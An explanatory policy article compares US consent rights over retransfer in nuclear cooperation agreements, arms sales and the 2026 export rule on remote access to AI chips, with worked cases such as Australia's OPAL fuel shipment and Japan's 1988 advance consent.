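# Supplier consent over retransfer: nuclear agreements, arms sales and rented AI chips

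## What a supplier can control after a sale

When the United States sells a reactor, a fighter aircraft or an advanced computer chip abroad, its government keeps some say over what the buyer does with it later. The buyer may need approval to pass the goods to another country, let an outsider operate them, or put them to a new purpose. A consent right is the legal right to approve or refuse such an act. The US statutes behind these rights date from 1954 for nuclear trade and from 1968 for arms. The rules for AI chips are much newer. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, traces their growth from October 2022. "Supplier" here means the supplying state, because the US government gives or refuses consent even when a private company built the reactor or designed the chip.

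Rented computing power is an awkward case for all of these rules. Suppose a data center in Malaysia lawfully bought US chips and now rents time on them to a company in China, which uses them over the internet. The chips stay in the building, and the Malaysian operator still owns them. Does the United States have a say in the rental?

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a license for such arrangements when they involve a large volume of computing and a customer headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. But this kind of rule has a different basis from the older consent rights and covers a different kind of act. The reach of any consent right depends on what it attaches to and whether the buyer's government agreed to it.

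### Used fuel, AI chips and rented time

Fresh fuel for most power reactors is uranium containing only a few percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. That concentration is too low for a bomb. In the reactor, some of the other uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. After a few years, the operator removes the used fuel, which is now intensely radioactive and about one percent plutonium. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium and leftover uranium from the rest, and the plutonium can then go into new reactor fuel or a weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civil nuclear sites, treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A large power reactor makes well over a hundred kilograms a year. So a supplier that sold uranium to generate electricity has a strong interest in what happens to the plutonium made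 from it after the sale.

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes as supplying the speed and computing power that supercomputing and AI need. Developers train an AI model by running such calculations over huge quantities of data, often on thousands of chips for weeks, until the numbers inside the model, called weights, have useful values. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A data center is a building that houses the chips in racks of servers and supplies the electricity, cooling and fast network links they need.

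Many companies that train or run models rent computing power from a data center operator instead of owning a data center. The operator gives the customer an account, the customer uploads a program and data, the chips run the program, and the customer downloads the result, which may be a finished model. A contract can cover one chip for an hour or a whole cluster for years. In US export policy, using chips over a network without possessing them is called remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The agency said it acted because cloud computing had grown, and customers could increasingly reach American computing power through data centers outside the countries to which the US restricts shipments.

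### Five things a consent right can attach to

The most familiar consent right covers who possesses the goods. A government that buys US weapons needs written US approval before handing them to anyone outside its own service, according to *End Use Monitoring* by the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the Pentagon body that runs government-to-government arms sales. Handing them over counts as a third-party transfer even if the equipment stays in the country. For example, a defense ministry needs approval to give US-supplied trucks to a private company in its own capital.

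Other rights depend on where the goods are. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2024) defines a re-export of physical goods as an actual shipment or transmission of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. A firm that trucks its own chips from its site in Malaysia to its site in Thailand has therefore re-exported them, although they never changed hands. US export rules treat a sale between two firms in the same Malaysian city separately, as an in-country transfer, which is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. In nuclear trade, "retransfer" means passing supplied goods, or material made with them, to another country or to an unauthorized person, so the term covers changes in both location and possession.

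A supplier's right can also depend on who uses the goods, wherever they are and whoever owns them. The clearest wording is in *22 USC 2314*, which covers weapons that the United States gives away. The receiving government must agree not to permit "any use" of them by outsiders without the President's consent, so even lending them requires consent. For chips, the rule depends on where the user is headquartered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a license to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. This applies even if the company is located elsewhere, so exporters have needed a license to supply a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore since November 2023.

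Control over use is separate because an item's purpose can change while its holder, location and user stay the same. DSCA's definition of third-party transfers therefore includes a change of end use, so an army that keeps its US equipment but uses it for a new purpose needs approval, just as it would to give the equipment away. Nuclear buyers promise not to use what they receive for any military purpose. The equivalent in the chip trade is the end-use control, a license requirement that depends on what an item will be used for, regardless of its destination.

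Finally, a consent right can cover what the buyer makes with the goods. Plutonium is the standard example. The US claim covers plutonium that forms in supplied fuel, and also plutonium that forms in other fuel inside a supplied reactor. But this kind of right has always covered only some products. The same reactor produces electricity, which the buyer can sell to its neighbors without US consent. How far such a right could reach in computing depends largely on whether a trained AI model is more like plutonium or electricity. Like plutonium, a model is lasting, portable and can be put to dangerous use. But an operator that sells computing by the hour would say its product is closer to electricity.

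In the Malaysian example, possession and location have not changed, so on an ordinary reading a right that covers only those two gives the United States nothing to refuse. A right over users is more likely to apply, but that is open to argument. The customer decides what the chips compute, which sounds like using them, but the operator could answer that its own staff run the machines and the customer only buys the output. Use and product depend on the job. A Chinese retailer's shopping recommendations and a Chinese laboratory's new model may run on identical chips in the same hall. The November rule avoids some of these difficulties by making the data center's own activity the controlled end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the license requirement, which applies to chips for data centers that supply significant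 computing power to the listed companies, with an exception for commercial recommender systems.

### A guaranty, a condition of sale, a regulation

Nuclear consent rights come from an agreement between governments. Before American companies can export a reactor, its critical parts or its fuel, the United States must have a framework agreement with the buyer's country that meets section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*). The State Department negotiates this agreement, usually called a 123 agreement. The Department of Energy must concur, and both consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses exports of reactor equipment. The buyer's side gives "a guaranty by the cooperating party" on most of the required points, including retransfer and reprocessing (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*).

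The duty therefore falls on the foreign government. The electricity company that runs the reactor has promised Washington nothing under the agreement, and its own government has to control it through domestic law. If something goes wrong, the United States complains to that government. It can stop supplying, and after a nuclear test it can require most buyers to return what it sold them. A foreign government can also hold the United States to the text once it has signed an agreement, and before signing, it can bargain, as Saudi Arabia did. In *Negotiating Nuclear Security*, published by the American diplomats' association AFSA, a former head of the State Department bureau that negotiates these agreements recalls that the first Trump administration repeatedly asked the Saudis to accept stricter IAEA inspections and to give up producing their own bomb-usable material. They refused both. Negotiations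 outlasted that administration, and the two countries' energy ministers signed a 123 agreement in July 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

In arms sales, the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* forbids the US government to sell a weapon to any country that has not first agreed to limits on transfer and use, and the sale document repeats those limits. The foreign government again has the duty to comply, but here its own forces normally hold the equipment, so it cannot as easily blame a private operator. The State Department decides every request for a third-party transfer. It also wants a promise from the next recipient, and DSCA notes that an official who can legally bind the whole government, usually in the foreign ministry, must sign it. If a defense ministry signs instead, the US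 embassy must confirm in writing that the signature is binding.

Unlike most breaches of nuclear promises, breaches of these promises have a domestic audience, because the President must promptly tell Congress about a possible substantial violation. The President, or Congress by joint resolution, can then find the buyer ineligible for further credits and, for misuse, for further sales. Commercial sales differ in that the manufacturer deals directly with the foreign customer and the US government is not a party to the contract. Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* points out that the firm still needs an export license from the State Department. US control over these sales therefore comes from a license as well as from any promise between governments, which makes it somewhat closer to the chip rules.

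Those rules do not depend on a promise from a foreign government. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* says they apply to "All U.S. origin items wherever located". They also apply to some foreign-made goods that contain American parts or are made with American technology. Coverage of foreign-made goods matters because factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips. The holder of a covered item needs US consent only where a specific provision requires a license. That requirement binds the private holder directly. Morrison Foerster stress that, under the November rule, it does so whether or not the holder took part in the original purchase. The rule can therefore apply to a Malaysian operator that bought its servers second-hand from another Malaysian firm.

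If the operator breaks the rule, BIS can act against it, for example by adding it to the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a license before selling it controlled goods. The operator can apply for a license or, until 19 January 2027, comment on the rule. There is no agreement or undertaking between the operator's government and the United States that either could invoke against the other. The US regulations also state that complying with them does not remove any duty under foreign law. If Malaysia forbade its data centers to turn away Chinese customers, an operator there could not obey both countries.

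Regulation's advantage is speed. BIS filed the November rule for public inspection on a Monday, and it was in force worldwide by Thursday. A 123 agreement for a power reactor takes years to negotiate and then lies before Congress for sixty days of session. An agency can also drop a regulation quickly. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, in January 2025, announced in May that it would drop it, and never enforced it. Who writes the rules can also change. BIS normally writes its own, but when it announced the November rule, it credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with the text.

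Without a promise to rely on, Washington has to pressure governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new chip license requirements or a lower standing in US export rules. The first reactions were mostly accommodating. Malaysia's trade minister said that local data centers should comply with the US rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Thailand promised closer scrutiny of data centers, Indonesia was reviewing the rule, and Singapore was working through the rule's details with US officials while insisting that it does not condone companies that evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026).

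A few days of statements are weak evidence of lasting cooperation. The same rule had just subjected all four countries to a license requirement for advanced chips, and Malaysia alone has drawn nearly US$100 billion of data center investment since 2021, so they had little reason to start a dispute. Their cooperation may well last. But a later government in any of them could end it without breaking a promise to the United States, whereas a country that has signed a 123 agreement could not.

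## Retransfer and reprocessing consent in US nuclear cooperation agreements

Section 123(a) of the Atomic Energy Act lists nine things that a 123 agreement must normally contain. Three of them give the United States the right to refuse if the buyer later wants to pass nuclear goods on, reprocess used fuel, or store bomb-usable material in a new place.

Most of the current wording dates from 1978. Until then the law barred retransfers "except as specified in the agreement", which let negotiators write exceptions. Congress deleted that phrase in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, according to *B-230201, Feb 29, 1988* (1988), a legal opinion from GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. The President can still exempt a proposed agreement from any of the nine requirements on security or nonproliferation grounds, but Congress must then enact a resolution approving it, whereas an ordinary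 agreement takes effect unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. According to Kerr and Nikitin, no agreement now in force was exempted in this way, although a 2006 statute separately excused India from some of the requirements.

### Moving, reprocessing and storing

Under paragraph 5, the buyer's government guarantees that what it received will not go "to unauthorized persons or beyond the jurisdiction or control of the cooperating party" without US consent. The guarantee covers nuclear material, a class of secret nuclear data, and whole facilities such as reactors. It also covers any "special nuclear material" (plutonium, or uranium enriched in the isotope 233 or 235) that the buyer makes with the material or the facilities.

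The United States controls transfers from a partner country to other countries more tightly than transfers within it. The US–UK agreement, published in Britain as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Cooperation in Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2018), allows transfers only to "duly authorized persons and undertakings". An attached minute leaves each government to apply this under its own laws. So if one British power company sells American fuel to another, British officials decide whether the second company may have it. The agreement with Japan likewise refers to persons whom the receiving government has authorized. Buyers of American arms, by contrast, need US approval for domestic transfers too.

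Paragraph 7 requires prior US approval for reprocessing and enrichment. For plutonium, uranium-233, highly enriched uranium and anything that has been in a reactor, it also requires approval for any other change "in form or content". A factory can therefore press fresh low-enriched uranium into fuel pellets without approval, but an operator needs approval to cut up or dissolve used fuel. The US–UK agreement expressly exempts irradiation, because otherwise running the reactor would count as altering the fuel.

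The US veto applies only to particular material, so a buyer remains free to reprocess fuel in which the United States has no rights. The Act does not require buyers to give up enrichment or reprocessing altogether. The United Arab Emirates did so in its 2009 agreement, which American officials then called a "gold standard". But by 2013 the Obama administration had decided not to require this of every buyer. In place of such a commitment, Vietnam's 2014 agreement had a statement in its preamble that Vietnam intended to buy fuel on the international market.

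Paragraph 8 covers the storage only of plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched above twenty percent, which someone could use in a bomb fairly directly. The buyer may keep these materials only in facilities that the United States has approved in advance. For plutonium made in a reactor, the requirement begins once reprocessing has recovered it from the used fuel, so a cooling pond needs no storage approval even though the used fuel in it contains plutonium.

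How much control storage approval gives a supplier depends on the agreement. Under the US–UK agreement, which is between two countries with nuclear weapons, approval is little more than notification. Each government keeps a list of storage sites and notifies the other of changes, and a change stands if the other government does not reply within thirty days.

### Plutonium from uranium the United States never supplied

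The phrase "used in or produced through the use of" extends these rights furthest. Suppose a country buys an American reactor and fuels it entirely with uranium from Kazakhstan. The fuel has been used in a US-supplied facility, and the plutonium inside it was produced through the use of that facility, so the country needs US approval under paragraph 7 to reprocess the fuel. If the right covered only supplied uranium, a buyer could avoid it by changing fuel suppliers.

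The retransfer clause is a little narrower. It covers special nuclear material "produced through the use of" a supplied reactor but does not mention material that is only used there. Under that wording, the buyer could return a fresh consignment of Kazakh fuel without consulting the United States. After a few years in the reactor, the fuel contains plutonium that the clause does cover. The buyer cannot ship the fuel without the plutonium, so it needs US consent to transfer the whole assembly.

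A supplier can gain consent rights without providing the whole reactor. The US–UK agreement defines "equipment" to include a pressure vessel, a complete control rod drive system or a primary coolant pump, and plutonium made through the use of any such equipment is subject to the consent rights. Read literally, the agreement would give the United States rights over all the plutonium made in a British reactor that contains one American coolant pump. However, exported items come under the agreement only after the receiving government has confirmed in writing that they will, so a government cannot be bound without its knowledge.

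When a US-exported reactor makes plutonium from foreign fuel, the buyer's duty to ask for US consent before retransferring or reprocessing it comes mainly from the guaranty its government signs under section 123(a). Section 127, the U.S. Code's *Criteria governing United States nuclear exports*, sets separate conditions that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies before it licenses an export. Its limits on retransfer and reprocessing mention plutonium made through exported "material", but not plutonium made from foreign fuel in exported reactors.

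Paragraph 9 extends the same idea to US transfers of sensitive nuclear technology, which is non-public information important to building or running facilities such as reprocessing plants. Any plant the buyer builds with that information is subject to all the requirements of section 123(a), even if every part of it is made locally.

US control can extend several steps beyond the original transfer, as a joint research project with South Korea shows. The two countries had been studying an electrochemical method of recycling used fuel since 2011, and the US government classed the method as sensitive nuclear technology. The Federal Register's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2013) sets out the conditions for sharing it. They cover the technology, including any version that South Korea later modifies or combines with its own. They also cover equipment that South Korea builds with the technology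 and nuclear material processed in that equipment. So if a Korean company designed an improved plant, built it from Korean steel and processed Korean fuel in it, the United States would still have a say over the resulting material.

This arrangement followed section 127's rules on technology and was not made under a 123 agreement, but the principle is the same. It was easier to accept because information already in the public domain was exempt and most of the conditions also bound the United States. Each government reported every year on what it held or had made with the other's technology.

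### Expiry and the right of return

Most 123 agreements run for about thirty years, but plutonium lasts for many thousands. Paragraph 1 therefore requires safeguards (accounting and inspection by the IAEA) for as long as the buyer controls the material or equipment, even if the agreement ends or is suspended.

The statute explicitly requires only safeguards to continue after an agreement ends. Whether the consent rights also continue depends on the text the two governments negotiate. In the US–UK agreement, the articles on safeguards, storage, retransfer, reprocessing, security and peaceful use all remain in force until the goods leave the country, or until both governments agree that nobody could still use them for nuclear purposes or recover the material in practice.

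Paragraph 4 gives the United States a right to demand the return of its goods, and of any plutonium made with them, in two cases. The first is if a buyer without recognized nuclear-weapon status explodes a nuclear device. The second is if the buyer terminates or breaks its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The UAE agreement also allows the demand if the UAE starts enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel.

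Taking back a reactor would be very difficult. The US–UK agreement requires consultations first and payment of fair market value afterwards, and the United States would be making the demand of a government that had just stopped cooperating with inspectors or tested a nuclear bomb. Stopping future supply is a more practical threat. Kerr and Nikitin explain that the United States must end nuclear exports to a country if the President finds that it has materially violated its agreement, unless the President waives the cutoff.

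### One request, from Sydney to Normandy

In 2025 Australia wanted to send used fuel from its OPAL research reactor near Sydney to the La Hague reprocessing plant in France. An Argentine company had built the reactor, but the fuel contained US-obligated uranium, which is subject to conditions under a US agreement. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Proposed Subsequent Arrangement* (2025) lists 186 fuel assemblies containing about 425 kilograms of uranium and 4,000.63 grams of plutonium, roughly half the plutonium the IAEA considers enough for one bomb.

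Approval takes the form of a subsequent arrangement, under the procedure in section 131 (*Subsequent arrangements* in the U.S. Code). The Secretary of Energy decides, but must have the Secretary of State's agreement and consult the Department of Defense and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For transfers of more than two kilograms of plutonium, another section requires the Secretary of Energy to ask the Department of Defense whether the material's physical protection will deter theft and sabotage.

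If State, Energy, Defense or the Commission thinks the arrangement might significantly contribute to proliferation, the State Department must write a public assessment. State normally has sixty days to do this, and Energy may not proceed in the meantime. Each of the four can therefore delay a request it opposes, but only Energy and State can block one.

The Secretary of Energy then makes a written finding that the arrangement "will not be inimical to the common defense and security". For the Australian fuel, the acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, an agency within the Energy Department, signed the finding on 30 April 2025 under delegated authority. The agency published it with a description of the shipment in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, on 8 May. An arrangement cannot take effect until fifteen days after publication, in this case 23 May.

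Because the fuel was going to another country for reprocessing, the Department of Energy also had to report its reasons to the foreign affairs committees of both houses and then wait a separate fifteen days "of continuous session". Weekends count but long adjournments do not, and the count restarts if Congress ends its final session. The two waiting periods can overlap. Congress gets no special vote when they end, so it would have to pass a law to stop the shipment. In an emergency, the President can replace the session days with calendar days.

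The same reporting rule applies to reprocessing inside the buyer's own country and to any later movement of more than 500 grams of the separated plutonium. The threshold applies only to this later movement, so the shipment of used fuel to France would have needed a report even if it had contained very little plutonium. Australia would have needed a second approval to take the four kilograms back after reprocessing. It avoided this by letting the French company Orano take ownership of the recovered material. Orano is to put the plutonium into fuel for civilian power plants in France or elsewhere in the European Union, or dispose of it on terms acceptable to the United States.

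Returning the plutonium to Australia would also have triggered section 131's strictest test, because Australia has no nuclear weapons. Before more than 500 grams of separated plutonium can go to such a country, the Secretaries of Energy and State must both judge that the transfer will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The most important factor is "timely warning", which means whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the country could make a bomb.

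The 1988 GAO opinion quotes a Senate report that explains the standard: the warning must come early enough "to permit an adequate diplomatic response". Detecting the diversion and responding to it must together take less time than building the weapon. Suppose inspectors would take four weeks to notice missing material. If the country needed ten weeks to make a weapon, diplomats would have six weeks to act. If it already had separated plutonium and a finished design and needed only two weeks, it would have the weapon before inspectors noticed the missing material.

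The State and Energy Departments argued that a broad range of technical and political factors was relevant to this calculation. GAO accepted political factors only where they would help the United States learn of a diversion or respond to it in time. In its view, a country's friendliness could not replace an estimate of how quickly its engineers could turn diverted material into a weapon. GAO's reading is closer to the words of the statute, which compare the date the United States would learn of a diversion with the date the country could have a weapon. But the detection date depends partly on politics, since an open country with a free press finds it harder to hide a weapons program.

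The full test also applies to reprocessing in newer plants. If a plant had handled power reactor fuel, or had US approval to do so, before 10 March 1978, the Secretary of Energy need only "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions. The Australian notice concludes in one sentence that the transfer will not significantly increase proliferation risk. It gives no reasoning, so an outsider cannot tell how closely anyone examined the question. Used fuel from OPAL left a port in New South Wales for France on 3–4 September (Australian Nuclear Association, 2025), about four months after the notice appeared.

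Section 131 also gives buyers some protection. It commits the United States to "timely consideration" of reprocessing requests, and Congress added that it did not intend a permanent or unconditional ban on reprocessing fuel that foreign countries own. Some agreements go further and give advance consent, so the buyer does not have to make a separate request each time.

### The next holder takes on the conditions

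Section 127 allows the United States to approve a retransfer only if the receiving country agrees to the same conditions, so that the US consent right does not end at the first approved transfer. The Australian fuel went to a member of Euratom, the European nuclear community, which already had its own 123 agreement with the United States. The notice cites both that agreement and Australia's.

Less sensitive material goes through the same process. A Department of Energy notice (2022) covers 640 tonnes of natural uranium bound for plants in the Netherlands and Germany owned by Urenco, a European enrichment company. The uranium comes under the US–Euratom agreement on arrival. Britain and the United States have dealt with such routine cases in advance by exchanging lists of acceptable destinations. A country can be on the American list only if it has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United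 States.

Once material has lawfully left Britain, the US–UK agreement no longer covers it, and the receiving government takes over responsibility from Britain. At every stage, a government has promised the United States that it will control the material, so the United States does not have to pursue the original buyer for what a third country does.

### Dividing the plutonium on paper

Converters and enrichers mix uranium from many mines, and nobody can later tell which atoms are American, so governments track quantities. Australia, a major uranium exporter, follows two principles, which its foreign affairs department (DFAT) sets out in the guide *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. Under equivalence, if a plant mixes 100 kilograms of Australian-obligated uranium with other uranium, 100 kilograms of the mixture count as Australian-obligated, and the plant may not substitute material of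 lower quality. Under proportionality, if a quarter of the material going into a reactor is Australian-obligated, so is a quarter of what comes out. The Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* compares this to a bank, which owes depositors an amount of money rather than the same notes they deposited.

The US–UK agreement applies a proportional rule to US rights when the American contribution was fuel, but not when it was the reactor or other major equipment.

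Suppose a country has agreements with both the United States and Australia. It removes 20 tonnes of used fuel, about a year's worth, from a large reactor, and the fuel contains 200 kilograms of plutonium. Assume that the US agreement follows the British model and that no other country has rights in the fuel.

| Reactor | Uranium in the fuel | Plutonium under US rights | Plutonium under Australian rights |
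|---|---|---|---|
| US-supplied | 20 tonnes Australian | 200 kg | 200 kg |
| Home-built | 5 tonnes US, 15 tonnes Australian | 50 kg | 150 kg |
| US-supplied | 5 tonnes US, 15 tonnes Australian | 200 kg | 150 kg |

In the home-built reactor, the US share is 5 ÷ 20 × 200, or 50 kilograms. In the US-supplied reactor, the US claim covers all 200 kilograms, whatever the fuel's origin. Australia's claim always depends on the uranium. The claims in the first and third rows exceed the total plutonium because the same kilogram can carry obligations to two countries.

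In all three cases, the country would need consent from both governments to send all the fuel abroad for reprocessing. With the home-built reactor, it might be able to ship part of the fuel with Australian consent alone if the American uranium went into separate assemblies. If a factory blended the uranium first, each assembly would carry a one-quarter American share. With an American reactor, the country would need US consent for all the fuel even if the uranium were kept separate.

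A buyer with several suppliers could face several slow approvals for one shipment. The US–UK agreement allows the two governments to agree that another supplier with equivalent rights will exercise them for all the suppliers. It also applies the proportional rule to "subsequent generations" of material. If US-obligated material later makes up a tenth of a batch of recycled fuel, a tenth of the new plutonium from that batch is US-obligated. The US-obligated share can shrink with each round of recycling, but it does not disappear by itself.

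A single batch of nuclear fuel can carry obligations to several suppliers. GAO's *Nuclear Material* (2016) describes how uranium could be mined in Australia, converted in Canada, enriched in Europe and made into fuel in Japan, then arrive in the United States with obligations to all four. Uranium from Namibia and Uzbekistan entered the United States unobligated because neither country had a nuclear cooperation agreement with it.

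Since the obligations exist in the accounts, companies can also trade them. A plant with obligated uranium can swap obligations with a plant that has the same amount and type of unobligated uranium, without moving the material. GAO counted 817 such exchanges in the United States between October 2003 and November 2015, nearly all by commercial firms. Companies told the auditors that they made these exchanges to supply uranium with the obligations customers had ordered and to avoid the cost and danger of moving it, and one said it could not operate without the practice.

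This system depends on accurate records. The US database handles about a million transactions a year, and GAO found its data generally reliable, but some plants had carried negative balances for long periods because they had traded away more of a given material than they held. Records of American material abroad were worse, and in 2011 GAO reported that US agencies could not fully account for it. The agencies rejected as unnecessary a proposal to reconcile inventories with every partner each year. The United States can therefore have a clear right to refuse a retransfer without knowing exactly how much material that right covers.

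Foreign rights also constrain the United States. Its last supplier of unobligated enriched uranium stopped production in May 2013. The only enrichment plant left in the country, in New Mexico, belongs to Urenco and uses foreign technology, so the uranium it enriches is foreign-obligated even if it never leaves the United States. The Energy Department needs low-enriched uranium to fuel the reactors that make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in US warheads. In 2016 its position was that it could use only unobligated uranium for this, and it was diluting highly enriched uranium from old weapons to stretch its supply. The US government evidently takes these obligations seriously, since it accepts them even when they inconvenience its own weapons program.

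### Why electricity needs no consent

Twenty tonnes of fuel also produce about a year's electricity for a large city. The buyer can export all of that electricity without the supplier's consent, because paragraph 5 requires consent only for retransfers of material, secret data, facilities and special nuclear material. The list leaves out electricity, even though the buyer uses the same reactor to produce it. The clauses on reprocessing and storage apply only to material, so they don't cover electricity either.

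Under the US–UK agreement, the retransfer consent requirement covers some materials made in a reactor but not others. Radioactive isotopes that a research reactor makes for hospitals count as material, so the promise of peaceful use applies to them. But the retransfer clause, where it deals with products, covers only plutonium and enriched uranium, so a hospital abroad can buy the isotopes without US consent. Electricity is subject to even fewer conditions. The agreement lists power generation as a peaceful use and does not count supplying a military base from a power network as a military purpose.

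The statute does not explain this choice, but it fits the danger Congress was trying to control. Whoever holds plutonium can turn it into a weapon, now or in fifty years. A customer who buys electricity uses it at once and cannot recover the fuel or copy the reactor from it. Selling power is also the reason most buyers want a reactor, and few would order one if each sale across a border needed foreign approval. The difficulty of tracking electricity is a weaker explanation, because uranium from different mines also mixes, as power does on a grid, and governments still account for it by share.

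Indirect uses are harder to classify. If a country ran an enrichment plant on electricity from a US-supplied reactor, it would, in a loose sense, be producing enriched uranium through the use of that reactor. The statute does not specify how close the connection must be. The US–UK rule on military bases suggests that supplying power through a grid is too indirect to count, but the rule covers only power "drawn from any power network". It would not clearly cover a reactor wired directly to a base, with no other customers.

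## Consent in advance or case by case: Japan and South Korea

The Atomic Energy Act requires a buyer to get US approval before it reprocesses used fuel, but it doesn't limit how early that approval can come or how much fuel it can cover, so the United States can approve a single shipment or a country's whole program for decades. Japan has had standing approval since 1988 to reprocess US-obligated fuel at listed plants. South Korea asked for similar treatment in the negotiations that produced its 2015 agreement, but the agreement instead set up a joint commission to discuss the question.

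### Japan's approval by list

Before 1988, Japan needed case-by-case permission to operate any reprocessing plant or to send used fuel to France or Britain, according to the Associated Press' *U.S. and Japan Reach Agreement to Update Nuclear Reprocessing Pact* (1987).

The main text of the new agreement seems to continue that practice. Under the US–Japan *Agreement for Cooperation* (1987), Japan may reprocess fuel or send it abroad only "if the parties agree", and may store separated plutonium only at places that both governments accept. (The agreement itself permits enrichment below twenty percent without further approval.) But Article 11 requires the two governments to make separate arrangements that settle these questions on a "long-term, predictable and reliable basis". The resulting implementing agreement, which GAO reprinted in its 1988 opinion, gives US consent for as long as the main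 agreement lasts.

The United States gives its consent through lists of facilities. The first list covers the plants that may reprocess used fuel, which are Tokai-mura in Japan, Sellafield in Britain and La Hague in France. Another covers places that may hold separated plutonium, such as the experimental reactors Fugen and Joyo, and a third covers the power reactors that may send used fuel to the reprocessing plants. Japan can move used fuel from a listed reactor to a listed plant, reprocess it and store the plutonium without asking the United States. The implementing agreement doesn't limit how much plutonium the listed plants may separate or store.

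A fourth list covers facilities that Japan was still planning or building. To bring a new reprocessing plant under the consent, Japan notifies the United States in writing of the plant's owner, location, capacity, material and starting date. Japan must also state that it has agreed on inspection arrangements with the IAEA and will physically protect the plant. The United States then has thirty days to acknowledge the notice, and may confirm only that it has received it.

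American influence over a new plant therefore comes earlier. Inspections there must follow a "safeguards concept" that the two governments have developed together, unless the plant will copy the inspection system of one already on the list. But if the IAEA cannot carry out the agreed concept, both governments must try to keep this from delaying the plant. Only a plant in a third country needs US agreement before it joins the list.

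Japanese fuel that reached the European plants at Sellafield or La Hague came under the US agreement with Euratom, so consent under the Japanese agreement could not authorize the return of plutonium to Japan. The United States therefore promised to consent under the Euratom agreement too. The promise covers shipments of two kilograms of plutonium or more, if Japan gives written notice beforehand and describes the transport security. Any other return of plutonium needs separate approval.

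Either government can suspend its consent, in whole or in part, to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or a threat to its own security. Events that could justify suspension include withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and a serious breach of an IAEA inspection agreement. The two governments must consult first, and the decision must be made at the highest level, only in "the most extreme circumstances". The suspension must be as small and short as possible, and while it lasts, the governments can still approve activities case by case.

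### The objections in Congress

President Reagan sent the agreement to Congress in November 1987. In his message (Reagan Library, 1987), he argued that advance consent would let Japan plan its energy supply with more certainty and show that the United States was a reliable supplier. He also maintained that the agreement met every requirement of section 123, so he did not ask Congress to approve an exemption.

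Majorities of both foreign affairs committees disagreed. In December, 15 senators and 23 House members wrote to the President, and the committees asked him to renegotiate the agreement or resubmit it as an exempted one, which would have needed a vote in favor. According to Milhollin's *Testimony* to the House committee (1988), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Caspar Weinberger, who had just left office as Secretary of Defense, also opposed the agreement. The Commission's concerns included the advance approval for plutonium plants that Japan had not yet built.

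The United States had already given advance consent in 1984 and 1985, when it granted Sweden, Norway and Finland thirty-year permission to send used fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing. GAO thought those agreements lawful. Britain and France already had nuclear weapons, and the Nordic countries still needed US approval to bring any plutonium home. Senator Alan Cranston and others had sued to stop the practice, but a federal court dismissed the case as unsuitable for judges to decide.

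The consent the United States gave Japan went further because it covered reprocessing inside a country without nuclear weapons and the return of plutonium to it. GAO found nothing in the Act that forbade putting approvals in the agreement. But it concluded that such approvals must also pass the tests in section 131, including the requirement of timely warning, and that nobody could apply those tests thirty years ahead, because Japan's technical abilities, the quality of inspections and its relations with the United States could all change. When GAO wrote, nobody had yet settled the route for bringing the plutonium home from Europe or designed the casks to carry it. By May, when Japan's parliament ratified the agreement, the plan was to fly 25 tons of reprocessed fuel home over twenty years, nonstop across the North Pole (the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988)).

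The administration replied that Congress was losing nothing, since it had ninety days to review the whole agreement and would have had only fifteen to review a single reprocessing request. GAO persuasively rejected this argument because, even with a longer review, Congress could not know in 1988 how a plant would operate in 2008.

GAO also proposed a compromise in which the agreement would set out the conditions for US approval of reprocessing, and officials would then handle each request under section 131 on a faster timetable. Japan would have known the criteria in advance, and Congress and the public would still have had notice of each approval. The administration saw no substantive difference between this and its own version, in which the consent depended on Japan continuing to meet the same conditions. But the administration's version let Japan proceed unless the United States intervened,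 while GAO's required a US decision first.

These objections had no legal force of their own. GAO agreed with the Congressional Research Service that only a new law could stop the agreement or require case-by-case approval. Congress enacted no such law, and the agreement took effect in July 1988.

### After the first thirty years

The agreement's initial term ended in July 2018. It continued because neither government asked for a review, but either side can now end it on six months' notice (The Japan Times, 2018).

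If the United States gave that notice, Japan could lose its standing consent while still needing US approval to reprocess, retransfer or store any of the US-obligated material it held. The articles that require this approval survive termination, but the implementing agreement, which gives it in advance, lasts only as long as the main agreement. Japan's best answer would be that Article 11 also survives, "to the extent applicable", and that the United States would therefore still have to negotiate a long-term arrangement in good faith.

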